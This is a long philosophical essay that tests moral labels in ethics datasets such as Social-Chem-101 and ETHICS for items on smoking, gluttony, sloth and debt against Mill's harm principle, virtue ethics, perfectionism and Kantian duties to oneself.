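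A Fountainhead Press textbook introduction to Mill objects that he does not discuss the social costs of apparently private acts, such as the possible effect of nightly drunkenness on the health care system. This is not quite fair, because Mill quotes a temperance campaigner who complained that the drink trade creates "a misery, I am taxed to support". He attacks the campaigner's broader claim to a "social right", which in Mill's view would entitle each of us to demand that everyone else behave perfectly, but he says little about the tax. He also accepts that the law may punish idleness in a person who receives public support, as almost everyone does in a country with public hospitals.

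A defender of Mill can reply that many smokers already pay towards their treatment through tobacco taxes. Mill approved of taxing alcohol and other stimulants to raise revenue, though not just to make them harder to afford. The objection would also apply to skiing, having children and living to 95, all of which can cost a health service a great deal. If the objection still succeeds, it shows that a smoker who takes more than a fair share of public money wrongs other taxpayers. Smoking would then be wrong in a country with public health care but not where smokers pay their own medical bills. An annotator could hold this view, but nothing in the rule about smoking suggests it.

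The argument from bad example is a little stronger than Mill allowed. He replied that anyone who sees the vice also sees its painful results, so the example should do more good than harm. This is implausible for smoking, since a passer-by sees someone relaxing on a balcony, and the cancer may come 30 years later. A better reply starts from his view that people should be free to recommend whatever they are free to do. If one adult may openly recommend smoking to another, it is hard to condemn someone merely for being seen with a cigarette. This reply does not cover examples set to children, because the harm principle does not apply to them.

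### Addiction and weak will

Mill asks whether society should protect adults who are no better than children at governing themselves. He replies that society had their whole childhood to educate them, and has itself to blame if many never grow up. He adds that people of independent character will rebel if others try to force them to be temperate. Neither reply deals well with addiction, as in the case of a man who started smoking at 15 and has been trying to stop ever since.

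In Mill's example of an unsafe bridge, if a man is about to step onto it and we have no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly. Some addictions may resemble these exceptions, in which case helping an addicted person, or even interfering, could be compatible with that person's liberty. This reasoning is close to what philosophers now call soft paternalism.

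Addiction gives us no reason to call smoking morally wrong. The less control a smoker has, the easier it is to justify intervening, but the harder it is to blame him. An annotator who marks smoking as wrong because smokers can't help it is citing a reason to blame them less.

### Devlin and shared morality

A government committee had recommended that Britain stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private, on the ground that some private morality is not the law's business. The English judge Patrick Devlin disagreed with that principle in a 1959 lecture, later reprinted in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965). He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together, so a society may use the law to protect them, just as it may protect itself from treason. He accepted that one man who gets drunk at home every night might hurt only himself, but asked what sort of society we would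 have if a quarter or half of the population did the same.

If half the population were drunk every night, many of them would neglect their children or be unfit for work. Mill could condemn these failures as breaches of duty without condemning the drinking. Imagining that everyone does something is also a poor way to judge one person's act. Becoming a dentist is not wrong, even though a society would soon starve if everyone did it.

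The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when private morals change. A society may survive with a different morality. The interviews by Haidt and colleagues raise a further doubt. Richer and poorer adults in the same city disagreed sharply about harmless acts, so it is hard to see how a common view of such acts was holding their city together.

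Devlin thought that what a society may enforce depends more on how strongly people hold a belief than on whether it is true. His argument could at most justify labels such as "most people here condemn this", and would not show that the condemned conduct is wrong.

### Eight items under new labels

Mill's fourth chapter and the consent maxim can be used to relabel the disputed items. An act is wrong if it breaches an obligation to someone else or exposes others to a definite risk they have not accepted. Otherwise, it is imprudent if it would be bad for almost anyone who did it, and a personal choice if it would be bad for some people but not others, depending on their tastes and aims. An item is undecidable as written if its wording covers common cases that would get different labels.

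The table applies the harm principle to two items from each of the four groups. Most are rules and examples that Forbes and colleagues printed. Two are rows of Social-Chem-101 as displayed on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. The items on physical risk come from the well-being task in ETHICS and the instructions on legality in Social-Chem-101.

| Group | Item | Original label | Who bears the effect | Assignable duty breached? | New label |
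|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and substances | Smoking | "It's bad" | The smoker and anyone who breathes the smoke | Only if others have not agreed to breathe it | Undecidable as written |
| Diet and substances | Accepting cigarettes from friends when you don't smoke | "You shouldn't" | The person who accepts | No | Imprudent |
| Physical risk | Eating a laundry capsule | Less pleasant than eating an apple; no moral label | The eater | No | Imprudent |
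| Physical risk | Using a phone while driving | "Depends/Tolerated" for legality; no moral label printed | Other road users and the driver | Yes, to the other road users | Wrong |
| Laziness and unused talent | Avoiding the chores you are assigned | "It's irresponsible" | The rest of the household | Yes, if the division of chores is fair | Wrong, though usually minor |
| Laziness and unused talent | Dating someone who has no ambition | Bad (−1); advice | The couple | No | Personal choice |
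| Money and lifestyle | Spending money on jewellery you can't afford | "Pressure against"; no moral label printed | The buyer, and perhaps creditors or children | Only if the buyer owed the money to somebody | Undecidable as written |
| Money and lifestyle | Avoiding paying off your debt | Expected or OK (0); social norm | The lender | Yes, if payment is due | Wrong |

The harm principle would almost reverse the original labels of the two Hugging Face rows. A worker scored dating an unambitious person as bad, but expected only about half of people to agree. Mill would say that we may avoid idle people but have no authority to tell others to avoid them. Avoiding a debt received a neutral score, although it deprives a lender of money. That score may be a slip, since the same worker recorded strong cultural pressure against avoiding the debt. Still, the row shows that Mill's approach would add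 some moral condemnation as well as remove some.

The Advice category would not have given the same results. In Hugging Face's *social chemestry 101*, another copy of the dataset, a worker categorised "never dating someone you do not have a preference for" as morality and scored it as good. Like the rule on ambition, it is about choosing a partner, so Mill would treat it as a personal choice too. Another worker put constant complaining under advice alone and scored it as bad. Complaining can be hard on listeners, so Mill might well call it inconsiderate, which makes it a minor moral fault.

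The label on the debt item can depend on whether the borrower has missed payments. The worker who wrote the rule was responding to a situation in which someone criticised his girlfriend "for not tackling her debt". If she has missed payments, she has broken her agreement with the lender, and "wrong" is the right label. If she has made every payment on time but hasn't tried to clear the debt early, the lender is getting everything she agreed to pay, and probably more interest than if she had hurried. Her conduct may then be imprudent, but she has not wronged the lender.

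The new label for smoking would depend on whether the text included someone else the smoke could harm. It would be "imprudent" for a smoker alone on a windy balcony and "wrong" for one in a room with a baby.

### Where harm-principle views disagree

People who accept the harm principle need not accept every label in the table, and they disagree most about the items labelled imprudent. On Mill's view, accepting a first cigarette or eating a laundry capsule is not immoral. Someone who treats the principle only as a limit on interference could still call both acts wrong, provided that nobody punishes or shames the person for them. Feinberg would say that neither act wrongs anybody, so the criminal law should normally leave them alone, but that they could still be bad in some other way. Someone who counts the cost to public hospitals as a harm to taxpayers could label accepting the cigarette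 wrong.

For the row on smoking, harm to others is a matter of degree. A few seconds of smoke in the street probably don't set back anyone's interests, while years of it in a shared flat may. Between these cases, a neighbour may just dislike the smell. Feinberg dealt with such annoyances under a separate offence principle, the subject of his second volume, but others might count them as minor harms. The two approaches could label smoking in a stairwell differently.

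Using a phone at the wheel is wrong for Mill even if the driver gets home safely, because he counts a "definite risk of damage" to others as well as actual damage. A view that counts only actual damage would have to excuse both this driver and a drunk driver who hits nobody. For assigned chores, the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A housemate who has to wash a few plates that someone else left has hardly suffered a setback, so Feinberg might find no harm that warrants legal action. He could still agree with Mill that leaving the plates is wrong. Mill thought that public opinion could justly punish a lack of consideration for others even when it violates no legal right.

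No version of the harm principle gives us a reason to condemn dating someone without ambition, as long as both partners are consenting adults. To find fault with the relationship, we would have to show that ambition is worth having for its own sake, or that settling for an idle life is a defect of character.

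## Virtue-ethical and perfectionist reasons to call sloth and gluttony moral failings

Two traditions in moral philosophy give reasons to criticise idleness and self-indulgence even when they harm nobody else. Virtue ethicists judge actions partly by the character traits behind them, such as courage or greed. Perfectionists hold that developing human capacities is good in itself, whatever the person wants. Either view might justify some of the labels that Mill would remove. But both are more convincing about whole lives and characters than about single acts, and most dataset items describe single acts.

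### Aristotle on temperance

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle limits temperance to bodily pleasures, chiefly the pleasures of touch in eating, drinking and sex. On his account, someone who delights excessively in music may be wasting time but is not "self-indulgent", one translator's word for the opposite of temperate. He mentions a gourmand who prayed for a throat longer than a crane's, and infers that the man enjoyed the feel of the food going down.

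According to Aristotle, temperate people want pleasures that are good for their health or fitness. They also want other pleasures, as long as these don't damage their health, are not ignoble and don't cost more than they can afford. Eating birthday cake would normally meet these conditions. Anyone who ignores the conditions, he says, "loves such pleasures more than they are worth".

On this view, self-indulgence is a fault in what a person cares about. Two people might eat the same enormous dinner for different reasons. One wrongly believes that she needs it before a long run the next day, and would eat less if a coach corrected her. The other knows he has had enough but keeps eating because nothing else that evening matters to him as much, and no information about calories would change his mind. His fault would also show when he had no food, since self-indulgent people are more upset than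 they should be at missing a pleasure.

Later in the book, Aristotle adds that self-indulgent people pursue excess by choice and for its own sake, and are therefore unlikely to repent. Weak-willed people do the same things against their own convictions, so it is easier to persuade them to change. The man who lives alone and eats until he feels sick most evenings wishes every morning that he had eaten less, so Aristotle would probably call him weak-willed. If he stopped minding, his character would be worse but the damage to his health would be the same, so Aristotle's judgement differs from a prudential one.

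He also thinks that self-indulgence deserves more reproach than cowardice, because fear can upset people so much that they throw down their weapons, while pleasure does not have this effect. He adds that everyday life offers many safe opportunities to practise moderation.

The weak point is how to decide what a pleasure is worth. Aristotle has a rough answer for hunger, because the purpose of the appetite is to make up a lack, and anyone who eats beyond fullness has gone past that purpose. But a cigarette or a necklace makes up no lack, so he can only appeal to what the "right rule" prescribes. Mill thought an adult was usually the best judge of what such things were worth in his own life, and Aristotle gives little reason to reject that view.

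### Gluttony as disordered desire

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas adapted much of Aristotle's ethics to a Christian account of sin. *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947) defines gluttony as an inordinate desire for food and drink, meaning one that reason does not regulate. Hunger itself is neither a virtue nor a vice, because reason does not control it. A man who eats too much because he thinks he needs the food shows only "some kind of inexperience". He is a glutton if he knowingly eats more than he should for pleasure.

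Aquinas accepts an older list of five ways to be a glutton: eating too early, too expensively, too much, too greedily, or with too much fuss over how the food is prepared. Only one of these concerns quantity and none concerns body size, so a thin man who cares about little except rare wines and perfect sauces could easily be a glutton.

Aquinas also does not think damage to health is what makes gluttony a sin. The glutton seeks pleasure, so any injury to his body is unintended. It can add to his guilt but does not directly determine how serious the sin is. Someone who defends the label "bad" on junk food by pointing to heart disease is therefore making a prudential judgement and can't cite Aquinas in support of it.

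Aquinas does not usually consider gluttony very serious. It is a venial (lesser) sin if someone wants the pleasures of eating too much but would not break God's law for them. It becomes a mortal sin if he makes pleasure his ultimate end and is ready to disobey God to get it. Aquinas thinks the sin is less grave because everybody has to eat and the right amount is hard to judge. A secular reader can keep the distinction between liking food too much and giving up everything for it. But without God's law, the reader loses Aquinas's reason for thinking that the serious form breaks a requirement.

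### Sloth as sorrow

Aquinas defines *acedia*, the word translated as "sloth", as sorrow at a spiritual good, specifically the divine good, in which a person ought to rejoice. He distinguishes it from laziness, or a mere dislike of effort, because anyone who seeks bodily comfort dislikes effort, whether or not they are slothful.

Sloth in Aquinas's sense can cause idleness and drowsiness, but also restlessness, chatter and idle curiosity, because people look for distraction from whatever makes them sad. DeYoung (2011), in *Aquinas on the Vice of Sloth*, suggests that we may confuse this kind of sloth with modern "virtues" such as diligence. A man who works every weekend to avoid thinking about how he is living might be slothful in this sense. *Vicious Sorrow* (2017), another study of the same text, also argues that the old translation hides much of what Aquinas meant.

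According to Aquinas, a person who is sorry to have been forced into good works that he was not bound to do has not committed the sin of sloth. A passing reluctance that reason does not accept is only a venial sin, and even holy people feel it. Aquinas adds that monks who fast are most prone to sloth around midday, when they are hungry and hot, because bodily weakness disposes people to sorrow.

### Fast food and a day in bed

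The items below are invented but match many short dataset entries in length and style. For each, the table lists the facts that would make it an example of gluttony or sloth, and some innocent explanations.

| Item | What would make it gluttony or sloth | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "I had a burger and fries for lunch" | The narrator knew they had eaten enough and went on for the pleasure | Hunger, a short break or a tight budget |
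| "I sent my steak back three times" | The narrator cares far too much about having food exactly right | The steak was raw |
| "I stayed in bed all day" | Something truly good fills the narrator with sorrow, and they have accepted this state of mind | Flu, a night shift, depression or a pleasant Sunday |
| "I worked all weekend again" | The narrator keeps busy to avoid what matters most | A deadline, or love of the work |

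If annotators marked any of these as bad, they would probably choose the burger and the day in bed. Yet the wording of those two items gives no more evidence of vice than the wording of the other two. None of the four mentions a motive, which is most of what matters for Aristotle and Aquinas.

A short text can describe gluttony if it includes the right facts. Haidt and colleagues' story of a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can eat more sweets comes fairly close to doing so. Aquinas considers it sinful to eat so much that one needs to vomit, and the boy is obviously not eating from hunger. By contrast, the Social-Chem-101 rule about avoiding assigned chores is poor evidence of sloth, because it is best justified by what the person owes the rest of the household.

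### Taylor on how vices damage the person who has them

Modern defenders of these labels need an account that does not depend on theology, and Taylor offers one in *Deadly Vices* (2006). She argues that sloth, gluttony and the other traditional deadly sins destroy the people they completely dominate and prevent them from flourishing, though she treats the mild forms as ordinary failings.

*Deadly Vices* does not appeal to a standard of the good life that the person might reject. According to the philosopher Thomas Hurka's 2007 review, it tries to show that a vice typically frustrates the desire it grew from. The glutton reasonably wants nourishment and warmth, but he looks for them in chocolate, which cannot really provide warmth. The want returns and he eats again. He also deceives himself to avoid looking honestly at his life, so his failing is more than ignorance.

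Sloth only partly fits this pattern. Taylor distinguishes indolence, in which someone thinks various activities worthwhile but finds them too demanding, from boredom, in which nothing seems worthwhile. One of her examples is Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel, who can hardly bring himself to get out of bed. According to Miller's *Review of Taylor*, Taylor holds slothful people responsible for their character because they implicitly assent to these moods. They are no longer fully agents pursuing their own projects.

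Miller objects to Taylor's similar claim that gluttons do not reason about values at all. A glutton might believe, after some thought, that the pleasures of eating are the best thing in life. He would be mistaken, but he would be making a value judgement. Miller seems right, and his glutton is much like Aristotle's self-indulgent man, who acts on conviction. Taylor's account fits compulsive eaters better than contented ones.

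Taylor's psychological claims rest largely on characters from novels. Mason (2008), in *Deadly Vices, by Gabriele Taylor*, defends this method but would also like support from clinical psychology. She points out that if Iago destroys people because he wants to feel worthy of esteem, raising his self-esteem ought to help. By the same reasoning, gluttons who are looking for warmth should eat less once they find it. This will be true of some people, but others may overeat because they like food.

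Even if Taylor is right about every glutton, it isn't clear that gluttony is a moral failing. She shows that gluttons have a powerful reason to change, but the reason is prudential because it comes from their own aims. Hurka reports that Taylor calls cruelty a distinctively "moral" vice because it harms other people. Her book may therefore support the label "deeply imprudent" better than "immoral".

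Hurka thinks this approach gets our reactions wrong. If a trait were a vice because it harmed the person who has it, we ought mainly to pity people for their vices, but he says that we feel anger at arrogance and envy, and contempt for gluttony and sloth. He prefers to define vice as an attitude that does not fit the value of its object, so gluttons value eating more highly than it deserves. This is close to Aristotle's view, and it explains why a contented glutton still has a vice. But feeling contempt for a vice does not establish that it is immoral. Mill, for example, allowed some contempt for self-regarding faults without calling them immoral.

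### Foot on virtues that benefit their possessor

Philippa Foot gives a better reason for grouping temperance with justice. Her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978) describes virtues as corrective, since each one counters a common temptation or lack of motivation. Industriousness is a virtue only because idleness tempts us, and temperance because pleasure does. Justice and charity correct our lack of concern for other people in much the same way. Foot thought that nobody could get on well without some courage and temperance, whereas justice and charity mostly benefit others.

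In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot compared defects of character with defects in plants and animals. In her view, an oak with weak roots is defective because oaks need strong ones, and a person without temperance is defective because human beings need temperance to live well. She treated judgements about justice and about self-regarding faults as judgements of the human will, and saw no deep reason to separate them. If she is right, Mill's boundary between immorality and foolishness matters less than he thought.

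However, even if two traits are defects for the same kind of reason, the acts that come from them need not all receive the same verdict. The owner of a stolen bicycle has a complaint against the thief that nobody has against someone who oversleeps on a free morning. Foot's view also doesn't support annotators who admire abstinence. She observed that temperance is not a virtue in some people, because it comes from timidity or from a grudging attitude to good things. Someone who never eats fast food, for example, may be afraid of enjoying it.

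### Hurka's argument from unused capacities

Hurka (1993), in *Perfectionism*, goes further than Foot and derives a theory of right action from an account of human goods. His view gives the following argument against wasting a talent:

1. Developing the capacities central to human nature, such as rationality, is good in itself.
2. Everyone ought to promote the greatest development of all human beings, including themselves.
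3. Someone who leaves a talent unused, when using it would not have held back any other development, promotes less than they could.
4. So that person fails to do what they ought to do.

The first two premises follow Haji's summary in *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (2010), which presents them as Hurka's theory of value and his fundamental moral principle. The conclusion matches a judgement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) that a person with extraordinary potential who settles for modest development has not fully met the requirements of perfectionist morality, because she could have done so much more.

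Many people will accept that knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, but it is harder to show that they are good because they develop human nature. Hurka (2014), in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics*, says he has become more sceptical of that explanation, though he still thinks knowledge and achievement are good. The argument does not need the explanation, because we could replace the first premise with a list of goods and adjust the rest to match.

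The second premise is the most important and the easiest to resist. If we say only that everyone has *a reason* to develop their capacities, wasting them is foolish but not wrong, like the careless investment. The stronger premise implies that people who waste their talents act wrongly, but it gives no special weight to their own talents. An idle violinist would be at fault in the same way as someone who declines to pay for a stranger's violin lessons. Most people who object to laziness think, as Kant did, that we have a particular responsibility for our own abilities.

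Perfectionists would also disagree with some of the annotators they seem to support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different people may develop best through art, study or athletics, so a dangerous solo climb could be among the best things in a climber's life. Hurka counts deep personal relations as a good alongside achievement, which means a relationship with an unambitious person might be well worth having, even if ambition is also valuable.

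### Goods and requirements

Critics can object that perfectionism is a theory of what is good, not of what anyone is required to do. Hurka (2014) draws the same distinction in *Value Theory*. Theories of value are about states of affairs, which can be good or evil but not right or wrong, because they are not actions. An unused talent is a state of affairs, so calling it bad does not show that anybody has acted wrongly.

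Hurka's second premise is meant to answer this objection by turning goods into requirements. Let P(*a*) be the total human development that results from an act *a*. On the maximising version of the theory,

*a* is right if and only if P(*a*) ≥ P(*b*) for every other act *b* open to the agent.

An afternoon in bed fails this test if the person could have done something else that led to more development. Sometimes they couldn't have, because exhausted people need rest. But an afternoon with a good novel also fails if practising the piano or teaching a neighbour to read would have led to more. Nearly everyone would be acting wrongly for most of the day. The label "wrong" would then be correct under the theory but almost useless, since it would apply to gardening as well as smoking.

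Under a more relaxed theory, people would need to develop only up to some threshold. An heir who has never learned to do anything might fall short, but a competent nurse who spends her free weekends in bed would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers thresholds a poor fit for theories based on human nature, since people who stop at the threshold may leave most of their potential undeveloped. Thresholds fit better with a list of goods, because a successful life plausibly needs only enough friendship, knowledge and art. On that version, perfectionists have grounds to criticise someone who wastes their life, but very little reason to criticise an occasional idle afternoon.

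### From a vice to a wrong act

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. A temperate person would not eat until he felt sick, so doing that is wrong by her test. This is probably the best argument for calling a single act of gluttony wrong.

Hursthouse's account also makes many other things wrong. A temperate person would not take an unnecessary third helping or sulk about a missed dessert. Aristotle counted wit as a virtue, so even telling a tedious joke might be wrong. Hursthouse's defenders can accept this and add that some wrongs are trivial. But calling an act "wrong" in this broad sense no longer implies that blame is fitting, and a dataset with only one negative label would give the third helping the same label as theft.

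If every act that comes from a vice were wrong, the same act could change from right to wrong without any difference in what the person did. If a glutton eats a sensible dinner only because the restaurant has run out of everything else, the dinner is still sensible. Acts can also be wrong without coming from a vice, as when a normally honest person tells one cruel lie.

The older tradition did not treat all sins as equal either. Aquinas says that only mortal sins involving injustice directly violate the Ten Commandments, and gluttony is not one of these sins. So even someone who accepts his whole theory has a reason to label gluttony and theft differently.

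### Whether one act can show a vice

A temperate person on holiday, a weak-willed person and a committed glutton could all order the same meal, so a description of the meal is not enough if the label is supposed to mark a vice. Evidence of repeated overeating would not be enough either, because weak-willed people may overeat for years, and Aristotle thinks they lack the self-indulgent person's conviction.

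Aristotle can reply that single acts matter because they form our character. He says we control our actions from beginning to end, but control only the beginning of a state of character, which then develops gradually and unnoticed, like an illness. On this view, a heavy drinker may now find it hard to change, but he chose the early drinks that made him one. This is a good reason to pay attention to small acts, but not to condemn each of them, since no single drink made much difference and most people who have a drink do not become heavy drinkers.

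Some texts short enough for a dataset can still show a vice, if they state the motive and the habit as well as the act. Annotators for the virtue task in ETHICS already answer questions about traits.

### Class, disability and body weight

The most serious practical objection is that people use the words "glutton" and "lazy" mainly for those they already look down on. According to familiar stereotypes, fat people are greedy, poor people are idle, and people with an invisible illness could get up if they tried. An annotator who reads one sentence about a burger or a day in bed has to guess the context, and is likely to rely on stereotypes. Participants in Stein and Nemeroff's experiment judged people morally by what they ate, even when the people described did not differ in weight.

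Defenders of the tradition can reply that it condemns none of these people. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that nobody would reproach a man who was blind from birth or disease, and that we blame bodily faults only if they were in the person's power. So spending the day in bed does not make a woman with chronic fatigue slothful. Aquinas counts expensive and fussy eating as forms of gluttony, so a rich gourmet is more likely to be a glutton than a parent buying burgers on a small income. Critics of prejudice about weight could even use his definition to correct it.

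This reply is right about the definitions, but Aristotle's own examples show some class prejudice. He excludes massage and warmth in the gymnasium from the pleasures that make a person self-indulgent, and another translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics* calls these the pleasures of touch "most appropriate to free people". He describes those who overfill their bellies as slavish. He justifies the difference by saying that the self-indulgent person's pleasure affects only certain parts of the body, but it is hard to see why that should make it worse. He also says that we blame people whose ugliness comes from a lack of exercise and care. Even if such blame were sometimes fair, it would require knowing the cause of someone's appearance, which strangers usually don't know.

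Perfectionists have a related problem with disability. Some versions of their theory give greater achievements disproportionate weight, so someone with a severe intellectual disability would matter less. On the most extreme version, only the lives of a few exceptional people count, and that person would not matter at all. A perfectionist can avoid this by rejecting those versions and judging people's failings against what they were able to do. By that standard, a disabled man who has done a great deal with limited capacities has wasted nothing. But an annotator would need to know what he could have done, and a one-sentence item rarely includes that.

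Gluttony and sloth may still be real failings, but the objection shows that outsiders are bad at recognising them from a distance, and that a model trained on outsiders' guesses could learn their prejudices.

### A label for character

None of these views gives a good reason to label eating one burger or spending a day in bed "wrong". A text might support a label such as "intemperate" or "slothful" if it covers months or years and shows a person's motives, what he knew and whether he could have acted differently. That label would judge his character over the whole period, and annotators could apply it without saying that he had wronged anyone.

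A man who eats until he is sick most evenings would, on those facts alone, count as weak-willed about food. If over several years he came to think that nothing mattered more than dinner, dropped friends whose company he had enjoyed and gave up work he had loved, Aristotle and Hurka would have good reason to call him a glutton, whatever he weighed. Calling each of those dinners morally wrong as well would require a further argument, perhaps that he owes it to himself to live differently.

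## Duties to oneself

If a man who overeats every evening owes it to himself to stop, he may be breaking a moral requirement even though nobody else has grounds to complain. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people have many such duties to themselves. These differ from duties that merely concern oneself but are owed to someone else. For example, a person who promises a friend to stop drinking owes it to the friend to stop. Nearly everyone accepts duties like that, but people disagree about whether the drinker could also owe it to himself.

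### What Kant thought we owe ourselves

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who could become useful in many ways by training a talent, but who is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself. Kant asks whether the man could want everyone to live by the same policy, as if it were a law of nature. He admits that a world of idlers could exist, but claims that no rational being could want it, because rational beings necessarily want abilities that will serve whatever purposes they adopt. That claim is doubtful, since a man with a large private income might reasonably prefer a life of leisure to skills he will probably never need.

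Kant gives a better reason to develop our talents in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He argues that humans differ from animals because they can set their own goals, and that respecting this capacity in ourselves includes developing the powers we need to pursue goals, whether or not we gain anything by it. Someone who neglects a talent therefore fails in a duty to himself, whereas a perfectionist would say that the unused talent makes the world worse.

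The duty to develop one's talents is imperfect, so it requires us to adopt an aim but doesn't fix how much we must do for it. Kant says that no principle of reason settles how far a person has to go, and he lets people choose between a craft, commerce and a learned profession. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to kill oneself, rules out a kind of act and doesn't allow exceptions just because we want them. Kant argues that a person who ends his life for some purpose of his own treats himself as a mere means and destroys a being capable of morality. He considers the maxim that nobody wrongs a willing person, and replies that no one can authorise himself to withdraw from every duty at once.

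Another of these duties forbids servility. Kant tells people not to let others trample on their rights, not to flatter or beg, and not to take on debts without full security. This might cover someone who buys jewellery on credit, but Kant objects to the loss of dignity and independence, not the waste of money.

Kant objects to gluttony and drunkenness because they stupefy people, who cannot then use their powers with skill and deliberation. He denies that the resulting illnesses make these habits vices, because damage to our own well-being supports only a rule of prudence. This fits his view that we can't have a duty to pursue our own happiness, since everybody wants it anyway. He does allow an indirect duty to look after our health and finances, because pain and poverty tempt people to do wrong. Kant therefore separates prudence from morality about as sharply as Mill does, although he treats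 many more self-regarding acts as moral matters.

Some of the duties to oneself that Kant listed don't belong on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* finds that many of his arguments depend on ideas about what is natural, and he used such ideas to condemn sex between men. He also classed giving away a tooth for transplanting as partial suicide, so an annotator who adopted his whole list would have to condemn kidney donors. The duties to develop one's abilities and to avoid servility depend less on claims about nature, so one can reject those claims and still accept these duties.

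### Singer's paradox

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that duties to oneself are impossible. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), gives his argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever A has a duty to B, B has a right against A.
2. Whoever has a right against A can give it up, and this releases A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.
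4. So nobody has a duty to themselves.

The conclusion follows when A and B are the same person. Suppose a smoker has a duty to himself not to smoke. By premise 1, he has a right against himself that he not smoke. By premise 2, he can give up that right and so release himself from the duty. But by premise 3, he can't release himself, so he never had the duty.

If Ann owes Ben five dollars, he can cancel the debt but she can't. If Ann owed the money to herself, she could cancel the debt whenever she didn't feel like paying, so it wouldn't really bind her. Muñoz's *Obligations to Oneself*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Kant had noticed this contradiction. Kant's solution was to distinguish two aspects of a person, so that the free, rational being binds the creature with appetites.

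People say things like "you owe it to yourself to see a doctor". Singer took this to mean that you have every right to go and would be foolish not to. He described such phrases as appeals to self-interest disguised in the language of duty (cited in 강 2025, in Korean). On Singer's reading, an annotator who writes that smokers owe it to themselves to stop is making an emphatic prudential judgement.

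The philosopher Anita Allen asks why we shouldn't take people at their word. Many would say it is morally wrong to accept humiliation just to fit in with a group, even if nobody else suffers. Singer can call this judgment mistaken, but it is hard to treat it as only a figure of speech.

### Duties that nobody can waive

Kant's followers give the most popular reply, denying either premise 1 or premise 2. They distinguish juridical duties, such as paying a debt, from non-juridical ones, such as caring about our neighbours because they matter. Juridical duties concern outward acts, and other people can enforce or waive them. Non-juridical duties also require the right motive. My neighbours can cancel my debt to them, but they can't stop mattering, so they can't release me from the duty to care about them. The Kantians agree with Singer that we have no juridical duties to ourselves, but claim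 that we have non-juridical ones.

Muñoz objects that a duty nobody may enforce is more like moral advice. This seems too strong. We can't force a man to be grateful to the sister who raised him, but most of us would blame him for ingratitude and not simply advise him to do better. Kantians still have to explain why neglecting one's own talents is blameworthy, like ingratitude, and not just imprudent, like a poor investment.

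Daniel Kading, one of Singer's first critics, challenged premise 2 with the example of a promise to someone who has since died. The dead person can't release the promiser, yet the promise still seems binding. The example may work, but it doesn't show that a smoker has a duty to himself, because he is alive and can change his mind.

Muñoz suggests another exception to premise 2, though he has no theory for it. Some duties may be too important to waive for trivial reasons. If a man agrees to let somebody torture him for fun, the torturer still wrongs him. Perhaps we also owe it to ourselves not to do ourselves terrible and pointless harm. Eating a laundry capsule as a joke might violate that duty. Smoking is a harder case because the harm is uncertain and the smoker enjoys the cigarettes.

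### Claims from one's future self

In *Duty to Self* (2021), Paul Schofield accepts premise 3 and denies premise 2 for harms that come later. Muñoz's *Review of Duty to Self, by Paul Schofield* illustrates the theory with smoking, which brings a little pleasure now and a lot of trouble afterwards. Schofield thinks we owe something to a person who could legitimately demand it from us. A smoker's wants and interests at 30 differ from those he will have at 65, when he can't climb the stairs. From that later perspective, he could demand that he not smoke now. Only someone who occupies the later perspective could waive the demand, and at 30 he doesn't yet occupy it, so he can't release himself.

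Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Bernard Williams's review in the London Review of Books, Parfit considered imprudence immoral and not irrational, because our later selves are rather like other people. Schofield instead assumes that the man of 30 and the man of 65 are one person, who sees the same cigarettes from two points in his life.

Muñoz thinks the theory forbids too much. Suppose a woman agrees to have her wisdom teeth removed this afternoon. She will spend an unpleasant hour in the chair, and by Schofield's rule she can't consent to that hour in advance. It is normally wrong to operate on unwilling people for their own good, so the theory seems to forbid her operation.

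Schofield could reply that the woman in the chair has no legitimate demand, because the operation spares her worse pain later. But then whether a demand is legitimate depends on the balance of good and bad over her whole life. Prudence depends on the same balance, so he would need to explain why a bad choice is morally wrong as well as imprudent.

Yuliya Kanygina raises a different problem. Suppose a man's smoking gives him a painful old age that is still worth living. If he had never smoked, he would have had a healthy old age, and the sick perspective would never have existed. It is hard to see how he could complain from that perspective, since not smoking would have replaced it rather than improved it. Schofield could allow the man to complain from the healthy perspective, even though it never exists. Muñoz replies that merely possible people might then also have a claim on us to create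 them, which few philosophers would accept.

Baehni (2023), who also reviewed the book, calls Schofield's argument the first compelling response to Singer's objection. That seems generous, but Schofield explains better than Kant why damaging one's health might be a wrong, because he starts from the damage itself.

### Releasing oneself

Muñoz accepts that a duty to oneself may be waivable but denies premise 3. For example, a student enrolled in a class has to attend, but can end the obligation by signing a form to drop the class. Thomas Hobbes argued that a ruler who can repeal a law at will is not bound by it. G. A. Cohen replied that the law binds the ruler until he actually repeals it. Muñoz says that duties to oneself likewise bind us until we release ourselves.

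He also tests premise 3 as a principle of logic. If ◊*p* means that *p* is permissible, Hobbes's idea becomes

◊◊*p* → ◊*p*

The formula means that if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is already permissible. Muñoz gives a counterexample in which he may ask his neighbour Carol to lend him her bicycle, but may not ride it until she agrees. The formula is therefore false, and the power to free oneself from a duty does not logically imply that one is already free of it.

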